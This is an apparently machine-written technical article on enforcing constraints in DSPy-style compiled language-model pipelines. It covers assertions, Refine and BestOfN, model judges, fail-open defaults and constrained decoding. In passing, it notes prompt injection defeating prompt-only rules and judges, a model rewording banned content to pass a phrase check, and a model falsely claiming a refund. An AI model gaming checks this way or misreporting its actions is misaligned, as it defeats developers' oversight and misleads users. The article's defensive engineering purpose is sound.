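# Constraints written in code for language-model pipeline compilers, and whether they can enforce refusal

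## Background: compiled pipelines and constraints in code

A language-model pipeline is a program that makes several calls to a language model, with ordinary code passing the results between them. A help-desk pipeline, for example, might use one call to classify a message, another to write a database search and a third to draft the reply. Each call needs a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Writing prompts by hand is slow, and the work may have to be redone when the model changes. A pipeline compiler automates much of this work. The developer declares what each call receives and returns, and supplies examples and a scoring function. The compiler then searches for prompts, and sometimes model weights, that make the pipeline score well.

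The main framework of this kind is DSPy (Declarative Self-improving Python), which began at Stanford's NLP group. The timeline on its home page, *Program, don't prompt, your LLMs*, runs from a forerunner, Demonstrate-Search-Predict, in December 2022 to the compiler in October 2023. Its developers list Databricks, Shopify and Dropbox among the companies that use it in production.

Developers usually have rules in mind as well as a score. For example, a search query must stay short, a reply must contain valid JSON, or a system must decline certain requests. Some of these rules can be written as a check, a function that takes an output and returns pass or fail. Whether checks can make a compiled system refuse reliably depends first on where in the system the rule is applied.

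### A small program and how it compiles

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, use a pipeline for "multi-hop" questions as their running example. These are questions that need facts from more than one document. A cut-down version fits in a dozen lines:

```python
class TwoHopQA(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self, search):
        super().__init__()
        self.search = search
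        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("notes, question -> query")
        self.write_answer = dspy.ChainOfThought("notes, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        notes = []
        for _ in range(2):
            step = self.write_query(notes=notes, question=question)
            notes += self.search(step.query)
        return self.write_answer(notes=notes, question=question)
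```

The string `notes, question -> query` is a signature. DSPy's *Signatures in depth* defines a signature as a contract between program and model that specifies the input fields, the output fields and an instruction for the task. A module is a component that carries out a signature using a particular method. `ChainOfThought` has the model write out its reasoning before it fills in the output field, while the simpler `Predict` skips the reasoning. A module can contain other modules, as `TwoHopQA` does. Its `forward` method is ordinary Python that makes three model calls and two searches on each run.

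To compile the program, the developer adds a metric, the function that scores an output:

```python
def right_answer(example, pred, trace=None):
    return example.answer.lower() in pred.answer.lower()

optimizer = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=right_answer)
compiled = optimizer.compile(TwoHopQA(search), trainset=questions)
```

The optimizer is the search procedure. `BootstrapFewShot`, one of the simpler ones, uses two copies of the same program, a teacher and a student, which may run on different models. The teacher answers the training questions. When the metric accepts an answer, the optimizer saves the inputs and outputs of each call in that run and adds them to the student's prompts as worked examples, called demonstrations. Other optimizers search more widely. MLflow's *DSPy Quickstart*, a tutorial for a tool that tracks machine-learning experiments, describes a search that first produces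 a pool of candidates and then picks the best by random search or a similar method. GEPA, which DSPy added in version 3.0.0, rewrites instructions. It records full runs of the program, isolates the part that belongs to one call, and has a model reflect on that part and propose a new instruction.

How much this helps varies by task. The developers' home page shows an email-extraction program that improved from 62% to 89% after a GEPA run over 200 examples, which cost $2.18. This is a showcase example, and the snippet beside it shows no separate test set.

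The compiled result is still a prompt that a person can read. A component called the adapter assembles it at every call, in an order that DSPy's *Adapters* sets out. The system message comes first. It lists the input and output fields with their types, explains the markers that separate the fields (by default, each field's name between hash signs and double square brackets), and gives the instruction. The demonstrations come next, each as a pair of messages, one with the inputs and one with the outputs that the model should have produced. The live notes and question come last. When the model replies, the adapter finds the markers, extracts the text of `query` and passes it to the program as a Python value. Compiling `TwoHopQA` with `BootstrapFewShot` therefore changes the demonstrations in two prompts but leaves the loop, the search function and the order of the calls as the developer wrote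 them.

### Why developers wanted more than a metric

`right_answer` scores only the answer, so the two search queries that the pipeline also depends on go unscored. Singhvi and colleagues note that a query can be so long and vague that it brings back irrelevant passages, and that the second query can nearly repeat the first and bring back the same passages. Plain code can detect both faults by counting characters and comparing strings.

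An example from DSPy's older documentation shows the first fault. The question is which actress appeared in the short film *The Shore* and was also the youngest ever to play Ophelia for the Royal Shakespeare Company. The model combined both descriptions into a 114-character query, which exceeded the developer's limit of 100. After being told of the limit, it wrote a 50-character query that passed the check. But a passage already in the notes named Kerry Condon as the youngest Ophelia, so half of the new query still searched for something the program had found. The check enforces only length, and the developer hopes that short queries will also be relevant.

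Singhvi and colleagues added the two checks to the pipeline and tested it on HotPotQA, a standard set of multi-hop questions. The retriever's recall (the share of the needed passages that the search finds) rose by between 6.5% and 7.9%, and the accuracy of the answers rose by between 3.4% and 14.4%. These results suggest that the checks often help at least a little, but the size of the effect is less certain because the second range is wide and the models date from 2023.

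The other problem arises during compiling, when a program can reach the right answer despite bad queries, for instance because the model could answer without them. The run passes `right_answer`, so the optimizer saves the bad queries as demonstrations of how to write queries. Singhvi and colleagues observed this in some cases with DSPy's basic optimizer. Checks on the intermediate outputs let the optimizer discard or repair such runs before it learns from them.

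For compiling, a better metric could do largely the same job as constraints, because a metric can check more than the final answer. The sample code on DSPy's own page about assertions uses a metric whose name suggests that it validates context, answer and hops. DSPy's *Flex*, on an experimental module, describes an optional argument through which GEPA passes the record of the whole run to the metric. But a metric like `right_answer` cannot work on live traffic, because it compares the output with a known correct answer and a user's question arrives without one. Checks on length or repetition need only the output and the inputs, so they can run on every request after compiling is over.

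### From assert statements to Refine

Programmers have used assertions to debug code for decades. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the programmer believes must hold at that point, and the program stops with an error if the condition is false. In 2020, Daniel Kang and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning with "model assertions", functions that check a trained model's outputs for signs of a mistake, such as an object that vanishes from a single frame of video and then returns. A model doesn't crash when it makes such a mistake, so without a check the error goes unnoticed.

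Language models led to two further lines of work, both from 2023. LMQL is a query language in which the programmer writes conditions on the generated text next to the prompt. NeMo Guardrails is an Nvidia toolkit that applies programmable rules to conversations with a model. Singhvi and colleagues cite all three as forerunners. They argued that the pipeline frameworks of the time, including DSPy, did not let a developer specify an arbitrary condition that the pipeline could use both to correct itself and to learn. The alternative was to add more instructions to the prompt, which they thought confused designing a system with finding out how to make a model obey.

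Their answer, in December 2023, was LM Assertions, a pair of constructs for DSPy. Each takes a true-or-false condition and a message for the model. In `TwoHopQA` the length rule would go directly after the call that writes the query:

```python
dspy.Suggest(len(step.query) < 100, "Keep the query under 100 characters")
```

`Suggest` expresses a soft constraint. If a check fails, the pipeline retries the call, and if the retries run out, it logs a warning and continues. `Assert` has the same form but expresses a hard constraint, which stops the program if the retries run out.

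Neither is current any more. The release notes for DSPy 2.6.0 contain the line "Prepare for assertions v2", and DSPy's *Output Refinement* names two modules, `BestOfN` and `Refine`, as the replacements from version 2.6 on. The old documentation now opens with a banner that marks assertions as deprecated and not supported. (The banner goes on to offer `dspy.Suggest` as an alternative, which must be a slip, since `Suggest` is half of what it deprecates.) In the newer style the developer writes a reward function, which returns a number, and wraps it around a module:

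```python
def short_query(args, pred):
    return 1.0 if len(pred.query) < 100 else 0.0

self.write_query = dspy.Refine(
    module=dspy.ChainOfThought("notes, question -> query"),
    N=3, reward_fn=short_query, threshold=1.0)
```

`Refine` runs the module up to `N` times, with feedback between attempts, until the reward reaches the threshold. `BestOfN` does the same without the feedback. A `Suggest` line inside `forward` could use any variable in scope, including the list of earlier queries, but the reward function for these wrappers receives only the inputs and output of the wrapped call. To rule out repeated queries, the developer has to pass the earlier ones in as an input or build a new reward function at each hop.

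The newest release is DSPy 3.5.0, dated November 10, 2026 on *dspy-ai*, pepy.tech's page of download statistics. The home page still announces 3.4.1, and the documentation for that version lists `BestOfN` and `Refine` as current modules. For 3.5.0, the only evidence is that its package page lists breaking changes to custom models, provider options, text completions and embeddings, and mentions none to these two modules. They are very probably still the replacement for `Assert`, though a developer who upgrades should confirm this with a test. Version 2.5.41, which predates the replacement, made up 6.4% of the package's downloads over the last quarter, by pepy.tech's count. Automated builds inflate such counts, but a reader who inherits a DSPy program may well find `Assert` in it.

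### Three places where a requirement can live

A developer could put the rule that a query must stay under 100 characters in one of three places. It could be prompt text in the instruction of `write_query`, a metric that deducts points for long queries, or code that runs with the deployed program, such as `short_query`. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Separating the Task from the Model* (Rivest and Miller, 2026), a conference talk on DSPy, divides a task in much the same way, into specifications, executable constraints and evaluations.

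The 100-character rule is not enforced when it is written as prompt text. The model may usually follow it or usually ignore it, and no part of the program checks. Optimizers also edit this text, so GEPA may reword or drop the rule if another instruction scores better.

When the rule is part of the metric, it applies only while the compiler runs. It makes the compiler more likely to choose prompts that produced short queries on the training questions. The deployed program keeps the selected prompt but does not run the metric. If that prompt produces an overlong query on one live request in fifty, the program still sends that query to the search engine.

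Code in the deployed program examines every query that passes through it. The same function can serve as a metric and as a reward, so the two are easy to confuse. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* explains that the program computes a reward during the live call to choose among several outputs, while the compiler uses a metric afterwards to choose among candidate programs. The source code of `BestOfN` shows that DSPy's developers wanted to keep the two apart. A reward function may itself be a DSPy module, such as one that has a model judge the output, and an optimizer that found this module inside the program would tune it too. `BestOfN` therefore wraps the reward function in another function, with a comment that this prevents it from becoming a parameter. For the same reason, a JSON state file, the usual way to store a compiled program, contains the tuned prompts but no checks. The checks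 stay in the Python source, so someone who edits `short_query` between saving and loading gets the new check with the old prompts.

These categories overlap slightly, since an output type belongs to two of them. If a signature declares that `urgency` is either "low" or "high", the adapter writes those values into the prompt and also checks the reply against them when parsing it. DSPy's *Expanding your signature* describes the parsing step, in which the framework converts the reply to the declared type and gives a warning when it cannot. An output type is DSPy's simplest requirement in code, and many developers use it without thinking of it as a constraint.

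The experimental `Flex` module treats its own source code as the thing to optimize, so GEPA can replace the whole implementation, including control flow, with a version that scores better. GEPA can therefore change or remove a check inside a `Flex` module as it can a sentence in a prompt, but it can't alter a check in the surrounding code.

A refusal rule can go in the instruction, the metric or the code. In the instruction, "Decline to give a private person's home address" is a request. In the metric, it favors prompts that led to refusals on whichever address questions the training set contained. In code, it can block the answer outright, but only if the code can tell a home address from a business address and a private person from a public one, which is much harder than counting to 100.

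## Deciding which requirements can be written as checks

The rule about home addresses is hard to check because it depends on facts that the reply doesn't contain. Other rules can be checked from the text alone, and one prompt often contains both kinds.

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film-streaming service that has a model write each user a note on why to watch a particular film. Over seven versions of the prompt, the developer asks for a concise note, then for one of at most 100 words. Later, the developer also asks for the genre, any cast members from other films the user has watched, and awards. The last version adds a ban on any mention of race, ethnicity or other sensitive attributes.

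### A sorting procedure

A developer can take each of these requirements through the same steps:

1. Rewrite the requirement as a yes-or-no question about a single output. If two colleagues could easily disagree about the answer, sharpen the question, as this developer did when "concise" became a limit of 100 words.
2. List the data that someone would need to answer it, and confirm that the program holds that data when the check runs.
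3. If string operations, arithmetic or a lookup always give the right answer, write the check in code.
4. If the answer depends on what the text means, but a careful person could give it from the listed data, put the question to a model.
5. If neither works, leave the requirement in the prompt, and consider whether the program could take away the model's means of breaking it.

Step 2 is easy to skip. TweetGen, one of Singhvi and colleagues' example programs, answers a question with a tweet and checks in code whether the tweet contains the correct answer. The check is exact but, like the metric `right_answer`, it can't run on live traffic.

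For step 3, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) offers a usable list of requirements that code can check, although its purpose is to score outputs for training. Its generator writes code only for counts of words, characters, sentences or paragraphs; required or forbidden keywords; and the response's language, format, punctuation, and opening or closing text. A model handles semantic, factual and stylistic requirements. A pipeline can also add checks against its own data, such as checking whether an order number exists.

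The film notes sort as follows:

| Requirement | How to decide it | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Code | The note |
| Names the genre | Code, if the list includes variants such as "sci-fi" | The note and the genre |
| Names shared cast members correctly | Code if the program holds cast lists, otherwise a model | The note, the cast lists and the viewing history |
| Leaves out race and ethnicity | A model, perhaps after a keyword search | The note |
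| "First, analyze viewing history" | Prompt only | The output may show no trace of it |

Sharpening a question can also change it. As with the short search queries, a 90-word note can pass and still ramble.

### Prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound

A rule that code could decide may still sit unchecked in a prompt, so a developer also needs to know how strongly the program makes each rule hold. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, who studied 496 places where open-source agents call a model, call this the assurance level of a constraint. They define three levels:

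- **Prompt-only:** the program states the constraint to the model and never verifies it.
- **Code-checked:** the program tests the value and rejects or repairs one that breaks the constraint.
- **Capability-bound:** the model cannot break the constraint because it lacks the capability, for instance because the program never gives it the tool.

Suppose a help-desk pipeline must not issue refunds above $50. A prompt-only constraint asks the model to respect the limit. Code can instead read the amount in each refund request and reject any above $50. The program can also give the model no refund tool, which prevents all refunds, including small ones, but the model can still write "I have refunded your $80".

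Weng and colleagues rank the levels by what it takes to break them. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model errs or follows an instruction that someone has planted in its input (a prompt injection). A code-checked constraint, they argue, fails only through a bug in the check. That claim is too strong for a model-judged check, because the judge can err or be misled by planted text even when the code around it is correct. Such a check is better treated as a weaker code-checked constraint. A soft constraint like `Suggest` also doesn't meet the definition, since it can let a bad value through.

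### Finding requirements in old prompts

Developers often record their requirements without meaning to, by adding a sentence to the prompt when an output goes wrong. Shankar and colleagues built SPADE to turn these edits into checks. They first studied 19 pipelines, each with three to 11 prompt versions, from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building pipelines. About 35% of the categories they identified across the edits were structural, such as a new output format, and 65% concerned content. These figures don't show what share code can check, because structural edits include line breaks added for readability, which require nothing of the output, and content edits include word limits and forbidden phrases, which code can check.

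For each edit, SPADE has GPT-4 describe what to check and then write Python functions that check it. A function may send a yes-or-no question to a model. In the main test, this produced between 15 and 106 candidate functions for each of the nine pipelines. Many were redundant, and some were so specific that no output passed.

Choosing among them is harder than it looks, because an output fails if it fails any one check. Shankar and colleagues use two measures, which they estimate from outputs that a person has labeled good or bad:

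- coverage = bad outputs flagged ÷ all bad outputs
- false failure rate (FFR) = good outputs flagged ÷ all good outputs

The FFR of a set of checks can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. Ten independent checks that each flag 3% of good outputs would together flag about 26%. In a pipeline that suggests outfits, 67 checks that each stayed within the 25% limit together flagged 88% of the good outputs.

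SPADE therefore chooses the whole set at once with an integer program, a standard kind of optimization problem with yes-or-no variables:

minimize |F′| + |G|, subject to coverage(F′) ≥ 0.6 and FFR(F′) ≤ 0.25

F′ is the set of chosen checks, and G is the set of all rejected checks that might catch a failure the chosen ones miss. Without G, the solver would drop a 200-word limit whenever none of the labeled outputs exceeded 200 words. GPT-4 judges which checks make others redundant, and about 82% of the redundancies it identified were real.

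Across the nine pipelines, filtering the checks one by one left 235, with an average FFR of 32%. SPADE kept 168, with an average FFR of 10%. (The reductions of 14% and 21% in the paper's abstract appear to be percentage-point differences.) Average coverage fell from almost 100% to 93%, and in the outfit pipeline from 97% to 62%. These figures probably overstate SPADE's performance, since Shankar and colleagues chose and measured the checks on the same examples, about 75 per pipeline and mostly synthetic.

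Mining edit histories did not last as the main approach. A public prototype of SPADE's generator drew more than 2,000 runs, but most users submitted only one version of their prompt, so there was no history to mine. Users clicked the download button in only 48 runs, though they could also copy the code from the screen.

A team with several of the same members then worked from finished prompts. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 prompt templates that developers had shared on LangChain's public hub, along with 12,623 criteria for them, about six per template. GPT-4o wrote the criteria by drafting a list, adding what it had missed, and removing anything incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or difficult to validate. When people reviewed the lists for 200 templates, they removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list and added almost none.

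Vir and colleagues also trained two small open models to produce such lists in one step. The models' lists scored about 0.82 for similarity in meaning to the reference lists, compared with 0.68 for lists from a single pass of GPT-4o. Because the reference lists came from GPT-4o's three passes, the result shows that a small model can imitate that process with less computation, but it is weaker evidence that developers would want the criteria.

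Neither paper counts the criteria that code alone can decide. PROMPTEVALS separates low-level constraints (format, length, choice from a list) from high-level ones (content, style, truthfulness), using a scheme that another team derived from a study of 51 developers. But its high-level group includes required and forbidden terms, which code can often find. And because GPT-4o removed criteria that were difficult to validate, the share of code-checkable criteria computed from this dataset would probably be too high. The nearest figure comes from *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which studies models that develop ideas over several turns under fixed constraints. In that study, 104 of 234 hard constraints (44%) contained a number that code could test. The share may well differ in a customer-service pipeline.

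### Checks that miss their purpose

A check can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Some users of the SPADE prototype had prompts that told the model to avoid unrelated ideas. GPT-4 turned this instruction into functions that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated" or "I'm sorry, I did not find anything related". A response can wander off topic without containing either phrase. Checks that detect refusals by stock phrases have the same problem, because a model can refuse without using them.

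Missing data can disable a check too. An example function in Shankar and colleagues' paper looks up the film's genre and tests whether the note contains it. If the record has no genre, the lookup returns an empty string. Python treats an empty string as part of every string, so the check passes whatever the note contains.

TweetGen has a similar fault in a model-judged check. The printed program uses a judge model to decide whether each tweet is engaging and whether it is grounded in the context. The judge receives the retrieved passages for the first question but only `context='N/A'` for the second, where it is supposed to answer no if the tweet includes significant facts that are not in the context. If the judge follows that instruction literally, every tweet that states a significant fact should fail. It might instead ignore the missing passages and rely on what it learned about the subject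 in training, in which case the check would measure plausibility.

Only the listing is known, and the experiment may have run different code. In the text, Singhvi and colleagues describe the check as testing faithfulness to the retrieved context, but the faithfulness scores they report don't show which version of the code produced them. The example is still useful because a program with this fault would run normally and return verdicts that look reasonable.

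For `TwoHopQA`, a groundedness check in the current style would pass the notes explicitly:

```python
support = dspy.Predict(dspy.Signature(
    "notes, answer -> supported: bool",
    "Decide whether the notes support every fact in the answer."))

def grounded(args, pred):
    verdict = support(notes=args["notes"], answer=pred.answer)
    return 1.0 if verdict.supported else 0.0
```

A developer can catch the TweetGen fault by giving the judge a few answers whose correct verdicts are already known. With "N/A" as context, a judge that followed the question literally would reject the good answers. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow constraints in conversation, tests its judges on known answers too. For each of 500 task-constraint pairs, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it, and four candidate judges had to tell them apart.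 Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones, so the test is better at finding a broken judge than at estimating how often a working one errs.

### What model-judged checks cost

The most obvious drawback of using a model to check a requirement is the extra calls, whereas a character count takes almost no compute. TweetGen as printed makes three model calls to produce a tweet and two more to judge it, and a retry adds more.

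Judges also make mistakes in both directions. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on everyday tasks, compared GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts on yes-or-no criteria with those of human graders and found that they agreed 89.9% of the time. The judge passed 12 of the 76 cases that people failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed. On safety criteria, people agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, though these samples are small.

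When violations are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false even if its overall agreement is high. Suppose that one output in 50 breaks a rule and that *ShellBench*'s error rates carry over. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge would catch about 17 of the 20 violations. It would also flag about 78 of the 980 good outputs, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The developer may accept that if each alarm triggers a retry, but probably not if it blocks the user's answer.

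Some of the disagreement between model judges and people comes from the questions themselves, since people also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which labels undesirable behavior in model responses, the judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter statistical test across 20 datasets. It replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks whether disagreement within the panel grows by at most 10%. Only 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings passed.

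When each judge used the best of five prompting techniques, 95 pairings passed. Part of that gain probably comes from picking the best of several attempts, but it also suggests that prompting can decide whether a judge is good enough. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which studies agents that revise themselves under a judge's review, reports a ceiling that rewriting the judge's rubric did not raise.

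Judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of explanations for software failures, judges passed about 90% of the explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used legal questions, the judge was more often too strict. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, sometimes because an accurate answer was less specific than the official one, and wrongly passed 0.9%. The closest evidence on groundedness comes from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), where judges decided whether sources supported a claim. They agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted.

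Agreement with people tends to be higher on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents that overstep their limits, found strong agreement on specific questions, such as which files an agent read, but weaker agreement on whether the agent had followed its instructions across a long log. *BenGER* (2026), on German legal reasoning, likewise found the highest agreement where the grading criteria were structured.

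When code can check the same requirement as a judge, code is usually the better choice. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, code flagged 0.5% of the cases with a testable number, while the judge marked 3.9% as not satisfied. Some of that gap could be real violations that a numeric test misses, so a developer should read a sample before discarding the judge.

Many rules need both a check in code and a model's judgment. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system that enforces policies on AI agents, gives the example of an agent that must summarize a file and email the summary to Alice. Code restricts the agent to reading that one file and sending a single email to her address. A model then compares the file with the email and decides whether the summary is faithful. It sees only those two texts, which leaves less room for prompt injection than the agent's full history would. If text in the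 file tricks the model into approving a bad summary, the email still goes only to Alice.

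## What happens when a check fails at run time

When a check fails, a program can call the model again to try to get a better output. If the new attempts also fail, the program must eventually stop retrying and either let a bad output through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). DSPy has four constructs for handling failed checks, `Assert`, `Suggest`, `BestOfN` and `Refine`, and only `Assert` fails closed by default.

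### Assert and Suggest

Singhvi and colleagues define both constructs with a few rules, in which e is the condition and m is the message. The number of retries so far is r, which starts at zero, and the developer sets the limit, R.

| Result of the check | `Assert(e, m)` | `Suggest(e, m)` |
|---|---|---|
| e is true | Reset r to 0 and continue | Reset r to 0 and continue |
| e is false and r < R | Add 1 to r and retry | Add 1 to r and retry |
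| e is false and r ≥ R | Raise an `AssertionError` with message m, which stops the program | Log m as a warning, reset r to 0 and continue |

The retry count r starts at zero, so a limit of R allows R + 1 attempts. The old documentation for Singhvi and colleagues' constructs gives a default limit of two retries, or three attempts.

Suppose `write_query` in `TwoHopQA` returns a query of 114 characters. The check fails with r = 0, so the program goes back to `write_query`. A wrapper module called `Retry` adds two fields to the prompt: `Past Query`, which contains the rejected query, and `Instructions`, which contains the developer's message, "Keep the query under 100 characters". If the next two queries have 105 and 102 characters, r reaches the limit. `Assert` then stops the program, while `Suggest` logs a warning and sends the 102-character query to the search engine.

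The two added fields are the only information the model gets about the failure, so the message should specify what to change. For example, in the documentation's check for repeated queries, the message lists the earlier queries that the new one must differ from.

By default the program goes back to the last module that ran before the check. That is the wrong module if the fault arose earlier. If both searches in `TwoHopQA` bring back irrelevant passages, a check on the final answer may fail, and the program will then retry `write_answer` with the same useless notes. The developer can name another module to go back to, such as `write_query`. (The paper calls this argument `backtrack`, but the documentation's sample code calls it `target_module`, so anyone maintaining old code should look up which name the installed version accepts.)

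A retry for one check can also break another that had already passed. TweetGen checks for hashtags before it uses its judge to check whether the tweet is engaging. One of its tweets, about the Treaty of Trianon, passed the engagement check but ended in "#HistoryUnveiled". Singhvi and colleagues suspect that such conflicts explain why the suggestions, run without compiling, barely improved TweetGen's overall quality.

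`Assert` also doesn't guarantee that a failed check will stop the program. A failed condition raises an ordinary Python exception, and a handler wrapped around the program determines what happens next. Singhvi and colleagues supplied handlers that switch the checks off, or that log assertion errors and suppress them. Someone who finds `Assert` in an old program therefore has to check which handler it uses to know whether a violation would stop it.

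The documentation recommended `Assert` for development, to catch errors early, and `Suggest` for evaluation, where a hard stop would interrupt the run. It did not specifically recommend either for live traffic. This suggests that DSPy's developers saw `Assert` mainly as a debugging aid, though with the default handler it would also have blocked bad outputs in production.

### BestOfN and Refine

Both modules take the arguments shown earlier for `Refine`, plus an optional `fail_count`. On each attempt they do the following:

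1. Copy the wrapped module, set its temperature (the randomness of the model's choices) to 1.0, and give the call a new rollout ID, a number that stops DSPy from reusing a cached reply.
2. Run the copy and compute the reward from its inputs and output.
3. Keep the output if its reward is higher than that of any earlier attempt.
4. Stop if the reward is at or above the threshold.
5. In `Refine` only, ask a model for advice if any attempts remain, and add the advice to the next attempt's prompts.

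The wrapper's temperature setting applies to the first attempt as well as the retries. If a module used to run at temperature 0, its outputs may therefore violate the constraints more often once it is wrapped, so developers should measure the violation rate with the wrapper in place.

If no attempt reaches the threshold, DSPy's `BestOfN` returns the attempt with the highest reward, according to its documentation. `Refine` does the same. Its source code ends with `return best_pred`, and nothing before that line stops an output whose reward is below the threshold. Both modules therefore fail open. They also return the output without its reward, so the calling code has to run the check again to determine whether the output passed.

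The output that they return may not even be the nearest miss. Step 3 replaces the saved output only when a new reward is strictly higher, and `short_query` gives every overlong query a reward of 0. With queries of 114, 105 and 102 characters, `Refine` would return the first, which the model wrote before it received any advice. A graded reward fixes this:

```python
def short_query_graded(args, pred):
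    return min(1.0, 99 / max(1, len(pred.query)))
```

Queries under 100 characters still score 1.0, while the three failures score about 0.87, 0.94 and 0.97, so `Refine` would return the 102-character query.

If a graded reward averages two checks, an output that breaks only a hard constraint scores the same as one that breaks only a soft constraint. The developer can give the hard constraint more weight, but should still check that constraint separately before using the output.

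#### The advice that Refine writes

`Assert` and `Suggest` use a message written by the developer, whereas `Refine` has a model write one. `Refine` gives that model the wrapped module's source code, the inputs and outputs of each call, and the reward function's source code, according to DSPy's guide to its module variants. `Refine`'s own source code shows that it also includes the reward and the threshold. The model then writes separate advice for each call inside the module, and `Refine` adds that advice to the prompt in an extra field named `hint_`.

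Giving advice for each call partly replaces choosing which call to backtrack to. If a developer wraps all of `TwoHopQA`, a bad answer can lead to advice for `write_query`. But each retry then repeats all three model calls, and the reward function receives only the question and whatever the program returns. The `grounded` check from the previous section would therefore raise an error, because it looks for the notes among the inputs.

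The model sees the check's code, so it can include the 100-character limit from `short_query` in its advice without any message from the developer. The code of `grounded` is less informative, because `Refine` copies only the text of the reward function, and the judge's instruction is defined outside it. A docstring inside `grounded` that states the rule in plain words would give the model more information.

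The main drawback is that the model may learn to pass the check without following the rule. If a function searches for banned phrases, the advice may be to avoid those phrases, and the next attempt may express the same forbidden content in other words. The function's text, including any customer names or internal notes in it, also goes to the company that hosts the model. `BestOfN` has neither problem because it does not show the check to the model.

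#### Errors and fail_count

`fail_count` limits the number of exceptions, such as a timeout or a reply that DSPy can't parse, not the number of outputs that miss the threshold. An exception inside the reward function also counts, and the module then discards the output because it has no reward to compare.

According to a comment in DSPy's tutorial, `fail_count=1` raises an error after the first failure. In the source code, however, the module with that setting tolerates an exception on the first attempt and raises an error only if the second attempt fails too. Setting `fail_count=0` doesn't make it stop at the first failure either, because the code treats zero as a missing value and uses `N` instead.

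The source has two further oddities:

- **The counter never resets.** Each exception that the module tolerates lowers `fail_count` for later requests too. With `N=3`, a module in a long-running server would tolerate four exceptions on first attempts, even if they were days apart. It would raise an error at the fifth without a retry.
- **The module can return nothing.** With `N` at 1 or 2, a new module whose every attempt raises an exception returns `None`.

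A developer can confirm both by wrapping a module that always raises an exception. The results may differ in later releases.

### Making either module fail closed

A short function makes both `BestOfN` and `Refine` fail closed:

```python
def run_or_stop(wrapped, reward_fn, threshold, **inputs):
    pred = wrapped(**inputs)
    if pred is None or reward_fn(inputs, pred) < threshold:
        raise RuntimeError("No attempt passed the check")
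    return pred
```

In `TwoHopQA`, the call to `write_query` becomes:

```python
step = run_or_stop(self.write_query, short_query, 1.0,
                   notes=notes, question=question)
```

If the reward function raises an exception during this second test, the program also stops, which is the right behavior for a hard constraint.

When a model judges the check, saving each verdict next to its output prevents a second test from changing the result. If DSPy's cache is on, the second test will usually reuse the first verdict. If the cache is off, the judge runs again and may return a different verdict, so an output could pass at the end even though every attempt had failed.

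If the reward function raised an exception whenever an output broke the rule, a new module with `N=3` would stop after three violations. But each exception would lower the counter that never resets, and `Refine` would skip the advice.

Another part of the program has to catch the error and decide what the user gets. Some violations are easy to repair. Truncating the query with `step.query[:99]` satisfies the length rule without another model call, though it may cut off a useful word. A refund request above the $50 limit can't be repaired this way, because lowering the amount would change the decision, so the program should pass the request to a person.

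Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on how much harm a bad output would do. An overlong query may retrieve worse passages, but it is usually better than no search, so failing open makes sense. An unauthorized refund costs money, and a leaked home address can't be taken back. DSPy's default is wrong for rules meant to prevent such outcomes, so the developer has to add the final test.

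### Constrained decoding

For some requirements the program can prevent a violation, so it needs no retry. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a required format, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then chooses. For a token t that the format allows after the text so far, the new probability is:

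p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Any token that would break the required format gets a probability of zero. If the format is JSON, for example, the model can't write a comma where JSON requires a closing bracket. Singhvi and colleagues list this technique among earlier ways to control a model's output, and cite papers from 2017 and 2019 on forcing chosen words into generated text.

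Under the assurance levels in the previous section, constrained decoding makes the format capability-bound. DSPy's usual parsing step is weaker because it checks the reply only after the model has finished. But constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities or support from the company that hosts the model, and a reply can still end halfway through a JSON object if it reaches the length limit.

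Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the output, but not that the content is right. Suppose a signature allows only "low" and "high" for `urgency`, and each value is one token. The model gives "medium" a probability of 70%, "high" 20% and "low" 10%. Constrained decoding removes "medium" and rescales the other two, so the program receives "high" two-thirds of the time. The output is always valid, but the developer never learns that the signature lacks the model's most probable value, which a failed check would have revealed.

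If the only valid outputs are "low" and "high", the model has no valid way to refuse, so a signature for a system that must sometimes refuse needs an output value for refusal.

Here is how the options compare:

| Method | What it can enforce | What changes between attempts | What happens if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Assert` (deprecated) | Any condition that code or a judge can test | The prompt gains the failed output and the developer's message | The program stops: fails closed |
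| `Suggest` (deprecated) | Same as `Assert` | Same as `Assert` | The program logs a warning and uses the last output: fails open |
| `BestOfN` | Any rule that a reward function can score from the call's inputs and output | The model produces a new sample from the same prompt | The module returns the output with the highest reward: fails open |
| `Refine` | Same as `BestOfN` | The prompt gains advice that a model wrote after reading the code | Same as `BestOfN`: fails open |
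| Constrained decoding | Formats that a program can enforce token by token | It needs no retry | The model can't produce a malformed output, but the reply may be cut off |

A pipeline can also combine these methods, using constrained decoding to guarantee valid JSON and then `Refine` for a rule about what the JSON contains.

### How much retries help

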